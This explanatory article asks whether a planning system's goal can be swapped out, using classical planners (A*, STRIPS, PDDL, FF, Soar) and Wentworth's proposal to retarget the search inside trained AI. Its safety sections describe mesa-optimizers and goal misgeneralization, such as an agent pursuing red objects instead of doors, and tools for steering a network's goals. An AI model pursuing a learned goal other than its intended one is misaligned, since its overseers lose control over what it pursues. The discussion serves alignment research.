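# Can outsiders change the goal of a planning system by editing a separate part of it?

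## What it means for a planner's goal to be replaceable

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that picks actions by considering what different sequences of actions would lead to. Route-finding software and chess programs are familiar examples. A planner's goal is the standard it uses to choose between possible outcomes, either a condition to reach (arrive at this address) or a reward to maximise (points in a game).

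A planner's goal is modular if someone can replace the part that holds it without rebuilding the rest of the planner. Retargeting means changing the goal that a finished system pursues while keeping its competence. Typing a new address into a navigation program retargets it, and the programmers know where the address goes because they made a place for it. Neural networks that have learned to plan are harder to retarget, because training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody labels what those numbers represent. The network may or may not contain anything like an address field. One proposal in AI safety research for controlling advanced AI systems depends on finding such a field and overwriting it.

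### The parts of a planner

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* introduces planning, in the section *3.2 State Spaces*, with a delivery robot that has to get from location A to location G. Suppose that the building has five locations and five corridors: A to B is 30 metres, B to D is 50, D to G is 20, A to C is 40 and C to G is 70. The robot's planner could then have these parts:

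| Part | What it is | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | The information that predicts what actions will do and shows whether the goal holds | The robot's location |
| Transition model | A representation of what each action does to the state | The map of corridors |
| Goal | A test that comes out true for acceptable end states | "The location is G" |
| Search | The procedure that tries out sequences of actions on the transition model | Extending routes from A, one corridor at a time |
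| Heuristic | A quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal | Straight-line distance to G: 60 metres from B, 70 from C, 20 from D |
| Value function | A learned estimate of the future reward obtainable from a state or action | A number for each location, higher nearer to G |

Not every planner has all of them. A search can do without a heuristic, but then, as the same textbook explains in *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, it takes no account of the goal until it happens on a path that reaches it. A common method that does use a heuristic, A* search, ranks each location n by

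f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled so far and h(n) is the estimated distance still to go. From A, location B scores 30 + 60 = 90 and C scores 40 + 70 = 110, so the search follows B first. It reaches D with a score of 80 + 20 = 100, then G at a total of 100 metres, which beats anything the route through C could offer. The plan is A, B, D, G.

If someone changes the goal to C and leaves everything else alone, the map is as good as before, but the heuristic still measures distance to G. The search therefore examines B, D and G before it reaches C and returns the right answer, the 40-metre corridor from A. A value function that the robot learned while delivering to G causes a worse problem. If the robot skips the search and moves to whichever neighbouring location has the highest value, it will end up at G whatever the goal entry contains, because the values also encode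 the old goal.

The straight-line heuristic is easy to repair because it comes from a general method of dropping some of the problem's constraints (here, the walls) and solving what remains. An earlier edition of the textbook, in *3.6 Heuristic Search*, describes this as the standard way to construct a heuristic. A learned value function, by contrast, usually has to be retrained.

### Goals, beliefs, plans and habits

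Cognitive scientists distinguish goals from other things that guide behaviour, and their distinctions also apply to machines. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two properties of goals. First, goals control behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon draws up a training schedule, keeps to it and turns up at the starting line. A desire may never affect what a person does, and a habit may affect it without serving any end. Second, goals combine with each other and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury lengthens the practice runs gradually, and starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Abel and Ho present these properties as the features that motivate most formal accounts of goals, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

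A robot's movements depend on both its goal and its knowledge, so changing either can produce the same movement. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver a parcel to the accounts office, and its directory places that office at G. Someone who wants the parcel at C can rewrite the goal or falsify the directory, and either way the robot will go to C. If only the directory was changed, a robot that can read the sign on the door will correct the entry when it arrives and carry on to G, whereas a robot with a new goal will leave the parcel at C.

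Editing a plan changes only the route. If someone overwrites the robot's stored route so that it passes through C, the route still ends at G, and if a locked door blocks the robot, it works out another path to G. A habit, by contrast, is a fixed response to a situation, such as "at B, turn left", which the robot carries out without calculating where it leads.

Animal psychologists test for habits by devaluation, in which they make a rewarding outcome unrewarding and watch whether the behaviour stops. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has learned to find water in a maze, and the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal representation. A rat that keeps going there is acting from habit. But moving the water changes a fact about the maze and leaves the rat's thirst alone, whereas letting the rat drink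 its fill beforehand would change how much it values the water. Similarly, when an experimenter moves a target and an artificial agent follows it, the result shows that the agent's behaviour depends on where the target is, but not that anyone can change the agent's goal.

Editing a goal also differs from editing behaviour directly. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the two goals and then planning gets the rat all three cheeses. A modular goal is appealing largely because an outsider can make one change and the planner works out the many resulting changes in behaviour.

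In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the goal takes the form of a reward function. The value of a state s is the expected sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. According to Abel and Ho, the stored rewards have meaning only through the preferences between policies that they represent. Doubling every reward changes the stored numbers but none of the planner's choices, so changing the numbers does not always change the goal.

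The format also limits which goals an agent can have. Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021 that no reward function that depends only on the latest step can express certain divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose the robot always passes through two junctions and may go left at both or right at both, but must not mix. Left-left scores higher than left-right only if going left earns more at the second junction, but right-right scores higher than right-left only if going right earns more there, so no assignment of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

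### Wentworth's proposal: "Just Retarget the Search"

The proposal to edit the goals of trained systems responds to a worry about where those goals come from. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

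Training selects a mesa-optimizer for its results without directly specifying its objective, so the learned objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent trying to reach doors and one trying to reach red things would score the same throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. The inner alignment problem is to make the learned objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers want.

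The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested a direct remedy for the inner problem. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds trained in the same world tend to arrive at much the same concepts. If so, an advanced AI will contain a concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process, one that accepts a goal as an input. Engineers with good enough tools for reading the network would then:

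1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve that concept.

If retargeting the search worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, since engineers would set the learned goal themselves instead of relying on training to produce the right one. Someone would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Engineers would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging before they set its goal. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) still has retargeting the search as its last step.

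Finding the right concept to aim at may be the harder part of replacing a planner's goal. Wentworth expects that engineers would have to express the target in the AI's own internal concepts, and guesses that this would be easier for "user intention" or "human mimicry" than for "human values". The target might also lose its meaning later if those concepts changed. One commenter on *The Plan* went further and argued that concepts like love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, so they may be unnatural for an AI with a different architecture.

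Another commenter doubted that minds have a place for an ultimate goal, arguing that a person's values are spread across drives, habits, principles and institutions. With a century of neuroscience, one might edit somebody to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but afterwards the person's other values would guide their behavior again. The reply was that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the plans they come up with are not much worse than their usual ones. Both could be right, since it may be easy to retarget a mind briefly but very hard to make the change last. In that case, an experiment that follows an agent through a single brief episode gives evidence only about brief retargeting.

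### Why a trained system might contain a general-purpose search

Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well, by any method. Wentworth found that many readers took "search" to mean listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow. A route-finder working from Los Angeles to Seattle instead solves smaller problems along the way, such as how to reach Sacramento or Portland, and never compares a long list of complete routes.

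The argument for expecting this in trained networks starts from the claim that training is more likely to find compact policies. If a policy needs few of a network's parameters, the others are free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it. Search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where listing every turn takes many words but describing a method for solving any maze takes few.

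Variety in the training environment pushes the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of why. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Installing a search that contributes x bits each time it runs costs f(x) of that power, and training spreads the remainder over all N situations. Each situation therefore benefits from

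(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. With a thousand situations, a bit spent on tuning adds a thousandth of a bit to each of them, while a bit of search at run time adds a whole bit to each. Installing more search pays for as long as the next bit of it costs less than a thousand bits of training.

The argument so far is for mesa-optimizers, which could each have a single objective built in. Wentworth adds a reason to expect a search that takes its goal as an input. Good search breaks problems into subproblems and solves those by the same method. A route planner that accepts any destination can call itself to plan the leg to Sacramento on a trip to Seattle, which a planner with Seattle built in could not do.

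There are also reasons to doubt that training will produce a search algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues say that their model rests on questionable simplifications, and that pressure for speed favours ready-made rules over search at run time. Training also improves a network in small steps, and much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before any of it improved performance. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the assumption low odds, partly because heuristics specialised for one goal can need much less computation than search.

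The recursion argument gives a reason to expect machinery that accepts subgoals, perhaps thousands of them. This is somewhat less than the proposal needs, because an outsider also has to find the place where the overall goal enters, which Wentworth calls the "outermost call".

### Probes, resampling and steering

Only experiments on actual networks can settle whether any of this machinery exists. Most of them work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists probing and steering among the lightweight tools that researchers use instead of a complete account of how a network works. Resampling, or activation patching, falls between probing and steering.

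A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. If a neural network drives the delivery robot, a researcher can record its activations over many deliveries, label each record with the destination, and train a probe to predict the destination from the activations. If the probe does well on deliveries it was not trained on, information about the destination is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. For example, a camera image of the parcel's label would leave traces of the destination in many places that don't influence where the robot goes. As a check, the researcher can train a second probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network of the same shape, and see how much of the accuracy remains.

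Resampling tests whether particular activations influence what a network does. The researcher runs the network once with a parcel for G and once with a parcel for C, then repeats the first run while copying in some of the activations from the second. If the robot now heads for C, the copied activations help determine where it goes. ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models that came up in the comments on Wentworth's proposal, first uses a similar method to find which parts of a model matter most for a given fact. It then changes those parts so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. That edit changes a belief, and copying activations between runs may likewise change a belief or a plan rather than the goal. Resampling also can only insert activations that some real input has already produced.

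Steering means adding to a network's activations or overwriting them with chosen values, without retraining. A common method subtracts the average activations for deliveries to G from the average for deliveries to C, then adds some multiple of the difference to the activations while the network runs. The researcher can try targets and strengths that no ordinary input would produce, so steering comes closest to the retargeting that Wentworth has in mind. But a large enough change to the activations alters the behaviour of almost any network, so a robot that no longer goes to G may simply have stopped working.

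### Five questions to ask of any planner

Whether a planner has a modular goal breaks down into separate questions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Can anyone locate the goal? In hand-built software it may be a line in a file. In a trained network, someone has to show which activations or weights hold it, and whether there are further copies elsewhere.
2. Does changing it change behaviour? The robot that follows its old value function ignores the goal entry altogether, so finding an entry with the right contents is not enough.
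3. Can an outsider aim it at any target? Some planners may accept only places on the map, or only the kinds of target that came up in training, and no planner can take a goal that its format has no way to express.
4. Does competence survive? The fair comparison is with the same kind of planner built or trained for the new goal from the start. Reaching C after an hour of wandering would count as a change of behaviour and a poor case of retargeting.
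5. Does the edit change the goal, or only a belief or a plan? Correct information about the world should undo the effect of a false belief, and a blocked route or a new starting point should bring a diverted planner back to its old destination. A planner with a new goal will keep heading for the new target through both.

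## Classical planners: the goal as a separate input

A classical planner is a program that takes a written description of a problem, including the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. The designers of the first planners wanted one program to work on many problems, so they made the goal a separate part of the input that anyone can find and replace. In practice, the heuristic is the main other part of the planner that depends on the goal.

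### The goal in GPS, STRIPS and PDDL

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It works by means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator (a permitted action) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator does not yet apply, the program sets a subgoal of making it apply and handles that subgoal in the same way.

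Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows the program as it transforms the logical expression "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two expressions differ in the order of their parts and in one connective. One rule swaps the two sides of the "and", another rewrites "if not-P then Q" as "P or Q", and a final swap turns "P or Q" into "Q or P".

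Each goal in GPS is a data structure of about 100 to 150 words of computer memory, and the core of the program contains nothing about logic. Newell describes a separate "task environment" that holds the facts about logic, including a table of which operators can reduce each kind of difference. A second task environment covers the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which is about crossing a river in a small boat. The table depends on the subject matter and not on the particular goal, so a user can ask for a different logic expression without changing it, provided that its author thought of the differences that the new goal brings up. Moving from logic to the river puzzle requires another table.

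STRIPS, a planner from the Stanford Research Institute, kept this strategy but changed the format of the goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, write goals as logical formulas. "Push a box to place b" becomes

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

which means that some object u is a box and is at b. A list of similar statements describes the current state of the world, and a theorem prover tests whether the goal follows from them. When the proof fails, its unfinished parts serve as the differences. GPS needed hand-written comparison routines for each subject, whereas STRIPS computes the differences from the goal formula itself.

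Nilsson and Fikes give the example of a robot at a, an object B at b and an object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS finds a three-step plan: go to c, push C to b, push B from b to k. Throughout the search, the program keeps a list of goals with the main goal at the end and subgoals in front of it. Someone who inspects the program mid-search can easily find the main goal. But the subgoals were derived from it, so overwriting the last entry leaves the program working on preconditions for the old goal. The clean way to change the goal is to restart the search with the new one.

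Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research had concentrated for many years on this way of stating problems. In 1998 a competition committee turned it into a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defines a domain as a description of what can be true and what each action does, and a problem as an initial situation and a goal. Most planners require the domain and the problem to be in separate files, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

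Ghallab and colleagues wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain. They left out "advice", meaning notes on which actions to use for which goals, but they expected most planners to need some and showed how to attach it. In their example, someone carries a briefcase between home and office. Moving the briefcase puts it in the new place and takes it away from the old one. A programmer can mark the first as the main effect and the second as a side effect, and the planner will then consider a move only to achieve the first. This saves time as long as goals look like "briefcase at the office". If a user changes the goal to "briefcase not at home", a planner that follows the advice will not try moving the briefcase, even though a single move would achieve the goal. The user can still replace the goal as easily as before, but the advice limits which goals the planner can handle.

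### One blocks world, two goals

In the blocks world, a standard test problem, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The domain has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
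               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

The documentation of the Robot Operating System, a software toolkit, includes a small problem of this kind, ROS's *PDDL Domain and Problem File Example*. Block C sits on B, and B sits on A. The goal is to turn the tower upside down:

```
(:init (clear C) (on C B) (on B A) (on-table A) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
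```

Suppose that a user instead wants to swap only the top two blocks, and changes the last line to

```
(:goal (and (on B C) (on C A)))
```

The same planner, with the same domain and the same initial state, now returns a different plan:

| Step | Goal: A on B, B on C | Goal: B on C, C on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from B | Unstack C from B |
| 2 | Put down C | Put down C |
| 3 | Unstack B from A | Unstack B from A |
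| 4 | Stack B on C | Put down B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack C on A |
| 7 | | Pick up B |
| 8 | | Stack B on C |

The user changed one line, and the planner computed everything from step 4 onwards. Editing the file doesn't make a planner any less competent, because the planner does exactly what it would have done if the file had always been written that way.

The planner's beliefs are also stored separately, in the initial state. If someone edits the initial state so that C is listed as already on the table, the planner will leave out the first two steps, and the real arm will try to lift B with C still on top of it. The edit doesn't change the goal, and the planner will return the full plan again once the user corrects the initial state.

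The format does limit the possible goals. A goal can use only the predicates that the domain declares, and this domain has no predicate for weight, so nobody can ask for the heaviest block at the bottom without first extending the domain.

### Where the goal enters the search

Many planners search with A* or a relative of it. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, define the algorithm for a network of nodes joined by links with costs. As in the delivery robot's search, each node n gets the score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come. The algorithm goes as follows:

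1. Put the start on a list of open nodes.
2. Take the open node with the lowest f. Break ties in any way, but always in favour of a goal node.
3. If it is a goal node, stop and return the route.
4. Otherwise close it and expand it, which means scoring its neighbours and adding them to the open list. Reopen a closed node if this route to it gives a lower score. Go back to step 2.

A* uses the goal in its test for a goal node and in h, its estimate of the remaining cost. Hart and his co-authors proved that if h never overestimates the true remaining cost, the route A* returns has the lowest possible cost.

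Now suppose that a robot moves on an open grid of 5 by 5 cells, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at (0,0), and (x, y) is the cell x steps to the right and y steps up. The programmers built its planner for the goal (4,4) and used the Manhattan distance, which is the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps:

h_old(x, y) = (4 − x) + (4 − y)

The new goal is (0,4), straight up from the start. The Manhattan distance to it is

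h_new(x, y) = x + (4 − y)

These are the scores of some of the cells, with g counted along a shortest route:

| Cell | g | h_new | f with h_new | h_old | f with h_old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| (0,3) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| (0,4), new goal | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4,4), old goal | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

If the programmers replace both the goal test and the heuristic, every cell in the left-hand column scores 4 and every other cell scores at least 6. The search goes straight up and takes five cells off the open list, including the goal.

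If they replace only the goal test, then g = x + y and h_old = 8 − x − y, so every cell on the grid scores 8. The heuristic gives no guidance, and the search order depends on how the program breaks ties. A common rule prefers the cell with the largest g, the one farthest from the start. If the program also tries "up" before "right", it goes up the left-hand column and reaches the new goal, (0,4), in five cells. If it tries "right" before "up", it goes along the bottom row and up to the old goal, then works back through the rest of the grid and reaches (0,4) last, after all 25 cells. Every cell also scored 8 on the original task, because every cell lies on some shortest route to (4,4), but there the same rule reached the goal in nine cells whichever direction the program tried first.

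Twenty wasted cells matter little, but the waste grows with the size of the problem. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the search would examine between a thousand and a million cells.

The stale heuristic also overestimates, giving 5 for the cell (0,3), which is one step from the new goal. The guarantee of a shortest route therefore no longer applies as stated, but the search still returns one here because Manhattan distance never changes by more than one between neighbouring cells. A step of length c from m to n adds c + h(n) − h(m) to the score, and this amount is never negative. Over a whole route to the new goal, the h terms cancel except for the first and the last, which are the same for every route. Each route's score therefore differs from its length by the same amount, so the route with the lowest score is also the shortest.

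A heuristic with bigger jumps doesn't provide this protection. Suppose a robot can reach its new goal by a route of length 2 through a or a route of length 4 through b, each split into two equal steps. If the old heuristic gives 10 for a and 0 for both b and the new goal, the search follows b and returns the route that is twice as long. So a stale heuristic can either just slow the search or also make its answers worse.

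### Computing a new heuristic from the goal

Hart and his co-authors took their example of a heuristic, the airline distance between cities, from what people know about roads. Later planners compute a heuristic from the problem file by relaxation (dropping constraints, as with the delivery robot's walls). FF, the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000, ignores the delete lists, which specify the facts that each action makes false. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) defines a planning task as (O, I, G), where O is the actions, I the initial state and G the goals. The relaxed task is (O′, I, G), where the actions in O′ have empty delete lists. Relaxation leaves G unchanged, so when a user edits G, FF computes the heuristic for the new goals.

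In the blocks problem without delete lists, an arm that has picked up a block still counts as empty, and a block with something on top of it still counts as clear, because facts are added but never removed. FF applies every action it can, adds the results to the set of facts, and repeats until the set contains all the goals. It then works backwards to pick out actions that produced them, and uses the number of those actions as its estimate.

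For the upside-down tower, the relaxed plan has five actions (unstack C, unstack B, pick up A, stack B on C, stack A on B), and the real plan needs six. For the swap, the relaxed plan has four actions (unstack C, unstack B, stack C on A, stack B on C), but the real plan needs eight, because a real arm has to put down each block before it lifts the next. FF computes both estimates without a programmer's help, but the second is much less accurate and makes the harder goal look nearer. A general method for producing heuristics can therefore work better for some goals than for others.

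An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation but estimated the number of actions needed for each goal separately and added the estimates. In Hoffmann and Nebel's example, two goals share one preparatory action, so three actions are enough, but HSP counts the shared action twice and estimates four.

FF repeats its calculation for every state it visits. The time needed to find some relaxed plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in all cases. *FFRob* (2016), which adapts the idea to robots that also have to plan their movements, explains that such heuristics need more computation per state but make up for it by greatly reducing the number of states the search explores. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) credits the technique with the best runtimes of its day, on problems far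 larger than earlier general planners could handle.

Another planner, Fast Downward, won the main track of the 2004 competition with a different relaxation. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, illustrates the method with two parcels, three cars and a truck that connects two cities. For each parcel, the planner builds a graph of the ways the parcel can move: from an address into a car, from the car to the highway, from there into the truck, and so on. The heuristic uses these graphs to estimate how many actions it takes to get each parcel from where it is to where it should be, ignoring some preconditions when parts of the problem depend on each other in a circle. The graph describes the roads and vehicles, and the goal only picks out a destination on it, so the planner can use the same graph if a customer changes the delivery address.

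None of these heuristics works well everywhere. No efficient method exists for all planning problems of this kind unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Hoffmann and Nebel developed FF on a set of standard test domains, and acknowledge that this biased the system towards those domains. Their results support the claim that one procedure can produce useful heuristics for many goals in many domains, especially domains with a simple structure, but not for every goal a user might state.

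### Stored distances and saved plans

A planner can also look up its estimates in a pattern database, a table of distances to one particular goal that programmers compute once, before the search. In the 15-puzzle, a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a 4 by 4 frame with one gap. A programmer might keep track of seven tiles and the gap, treat the other eight tiles as identical, and search backwards from the goal to find the fewest moves from every arrangement. The table then has 16 × 15 × … × 9 entries, or about 519 million.

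These entries come from relaxation, as FF's estimates do, but each of the 519 million was computed for the old goal. If the new goal only permutes the tiles, a programmer can rename them before each lookup and keep the table. If the gap has to end up in an inner square instead of a corner, the programmer has to compute the table again. Until then, the planner tests for the new goal correctly, but its table still estimates the distance to the old one.

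Planners can also store plans as macros, which are sequences of actions that the planner reuses as single actions. Nilsson and Fikes proposed this for STRIPS, which could turn a solved problem into a new operator. If STRIPS saved the exact plan that brought B to k, the new operator would help only with that task. They therefore suggested replacing the specific names in the goal with parameters, so that the operator could bring other objects to other places, and they expected this generalisation to be difficult.

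A macro from old tasks does less harm than an out-of-date table of distances. The original actions are still available, so the planner can reach any goal it could reach before, but it must consider one more option at every step, and that option may never help. *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* takes the more optimistic view that stored solutions speed up the search for a wide range of goals, because the same subproblems keep recurring in the same environment. For the robot, "get through the door" would be worth storing for almost any delivery, unlike "put B at k".

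### Does a new goal need a new heuristic?

Rohin Shah raised a general version of the 25-cell problem in the comments on Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search inside trained AI systems. If a system runs something like A*, engineers who want to retarget it have to change both the goal and the heuristic. Shah argued that even if they knew exactly which goal they wanted, they would not know how to write the matching heuristic, because heuristics are very specific to a setting and a goal. Shah also expected more capable systems to need more specialised heuristics than today's systems do.

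Wentworth replied that relaxation generates heuristics automatically. For example, straight-line distance works for any pair of start and end points in a maze. On this view, many heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. Wentworth's longer essay on general-purpose search gives an everyday example. A person with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they plan to buy groceries, meet a colleague or see a film, because their lack of time is the same constraint for each goal.

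On the grid, the formula for Manhattan distance depends only on how the robot moves, and it takes the goal's coordinates as input. Once the distances to (4,4) have been calculated and stored, they are specific to that goal. If the planner keeps the formula and reads the coordinates from the same place as the goal test, one edit updates both the test and the estimates. If it keeps the stored distances instead, it will search for the new goal using estimates for the old one.

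Shah's argument therefore shows that an editable goal test is not enough to make a search retargetable, since the search may depend for its speed on estimates that do not change when the goal test is edited. It does not show that a trained system's estimates must be of that kind. Wentworth's argument shows that heuristics can change with the goal, as they do in FF and Fast Downward. Wentworth calls relaxation an existence proof, but it does not show that training will produce anything similar.

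The two then narrowed their disagreement to the system's design. Shah distinguished between an AI system that is itself an A* search for one fixed goal and a system that calls a search as a subroutine for many different problems. In the first, Shah saw no reason why training would not build in every goal-specific shortcut that improves efficiency. Wentworth had the second in mind, with heuristics either generated inside the search or drawn from a general-purpose library. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But Shah still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

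Relaxation also needs constraints that can be dropped one at a time. FF can ignore the delete lists because a PDDL file states them separately. Commenting on Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang objected that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, since a system must already represent the problem in a way that shows which parts it can leave out. In a trained network nobody has written the constraints down, so researchers who edit its goal have to measure whether its estimates change to match the new goal.

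## Soar and ACT-R: goals in working memory and in learned rules

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, which are fixed frameworks for memory, decision-making and learning to which a programmer adds knowledge about particular tasks. Unlike most classical planners, they learn from practice by turning reasoning they have done once into rules that give the answer directly the next time. Both can hold the current goal in working memory, where a programmer can easily replace it, but the rules they learn may or may not refer to that goal.

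### How Soar chooses an action

Allen Newell, who had earlier worked on GPS, developed Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. A Soar program consists of if-then rules. Working memory holds the facts that the rules test, such as what the agent perceives and what it has worked out so far. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, sorts the main rules by their job. Some propose operators (possible actions), some compare the proposed operators, and some carry out the operator that Soar selects. Soar runs them in a repeating cycle:

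1. Input: new information from the environment enters working memory.
2. Proposal: all the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. They draw inferences, propose operators and create preferences, such as "this move is better than that one".
3. Decision: a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. Application: further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory or issuing commands.
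5. Output: the commands go to the robot or simulator.

The cycle cannot continue when no rule proposes an operator, the preferences do not determine which one to choose, or no rule can carry out the chosen one. This is called an impasse. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace in working memory with a link back to the original state. There it can try out operators on a copy of the situation and send back a preference for the one that works. If it reaches another impasse in the substate, it creates a further substate. Soar therefore plans only when its existing rules do not determine what to do next.

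### Explicit and implicit goals

Soar automatically creates a goal to resolve each impasse, but the programmer supplies the goal of the task. According to Soar's manual, the task goal can be an explicit structure in working memory, which general rules compare with the current state. It can also be implicit in a rule that tests for particular features of the state. The manual describes many advantages of explicit goals, but notes that some goals are hard to represent that way.

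The manual's example is a blocks world with blocks A, B and C on a table, and its goal is implicit. The task is to build a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. *Blocksworld Soar Rules* (Laird, 1995) writes this tower into a single rule, which prints a message and halts the program when the tower is complete. Another rule marks all possible moves as equally good, so Soar moves blocks at random until the tower appears. If someone rewrites the halting rule to specify a different tower, the program will move blocks at random until it has built that one. No other rule depends on the goal, which makes the goal easy to change but also means that the program does not plan.

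The Soar tutorial *Planning and Learning* explains how to turn a program of this kind into a planner. The programmer removes the statement that all moves are equally good, so Soar has no basis for choosing and reaches a tie impasse. In the resulting substate, Soar applies a move to a copy of the state and checks for success. If it has not succeeded yet, it chooses another move in the same way and looks further ahead. When it reaches the goal, it creates a "best" preference for the move that started the successful path. The tutorial's puzzles store the goal explicitly in working memory, in an entry called "desired", and a success rule compares this entry with the copied state.

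### How Soar learns a rule

Looking ahead takes time, and without learning Soar would have to repeat it whenever the same choice came up. Chunking, which programmers have to switch on, saves the result as a new rule. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes the method in detail, and in outline it works like this:

1. A rule in the substate produces a result, which means something that affects a higher state, such as a preference for a move.
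2. Soar looks up which facts that rule matched.
3. If a fact belongs to a higher state, it becomes a condition of the new rule. If the fact arose inside the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that created it and repeats the check.
4. Soar replaces specific objects and values with variables wherever the reasoning did not depend on them.
5. The result becomes the action of the new rule, which Soar can use immediately.

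The next time the conditions hold, the new rule supplies the preference before any impasse arises. Soar then selects the move without creating a substate or checking for success.

A learned rule tests only the conditions that the original reasoning tested. In the tutorial's missionaries and cannibals puzzle, cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank. Soar finds that taking one missionary across alone breaks this constraint, and may learn to reject any crossing with one missionary, including those with a cannibal as well, which can be safe. The program may then get stuck halfway through the puzzle. To prevent this, the programmer has to change the rules that carry out a crossing so that they test how many kinds of passenger are in the boat.

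### Asking for a different tower

The same principle determines whether a learned rule depends on the goal. Suppose that a programmer builds two planning versions of the blocks program. In the explicit version, working memory has a goal entry that lists the blocks from top to bottom, "A, B, C", and the success rule compares the imagined tower with this list. In the implicit version, the success rule itself names A, B and C. (The tutorial's look-ahead rules need some object to stand for the goal, so the implicit version has an entry, but it is empty.)

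Both programs start with all three blocks on the table. Suppose that their look-ahead first tries moving B onto C and then A onto B, which completes the tower. One can work out by hand what chunking should produce. In the implicit version, Soar learns two rules:

- If A, B and C are all clear and C is on the table, moving B onto C is best.
- If B is on C, C is on the table, and A and B are clear, moving A onto B is best.

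In the explicit version, success also depended on the goal entry, which belongs to the original state. Soar therefore adds a condition to both rules that the goal entry must be "A, B, C".

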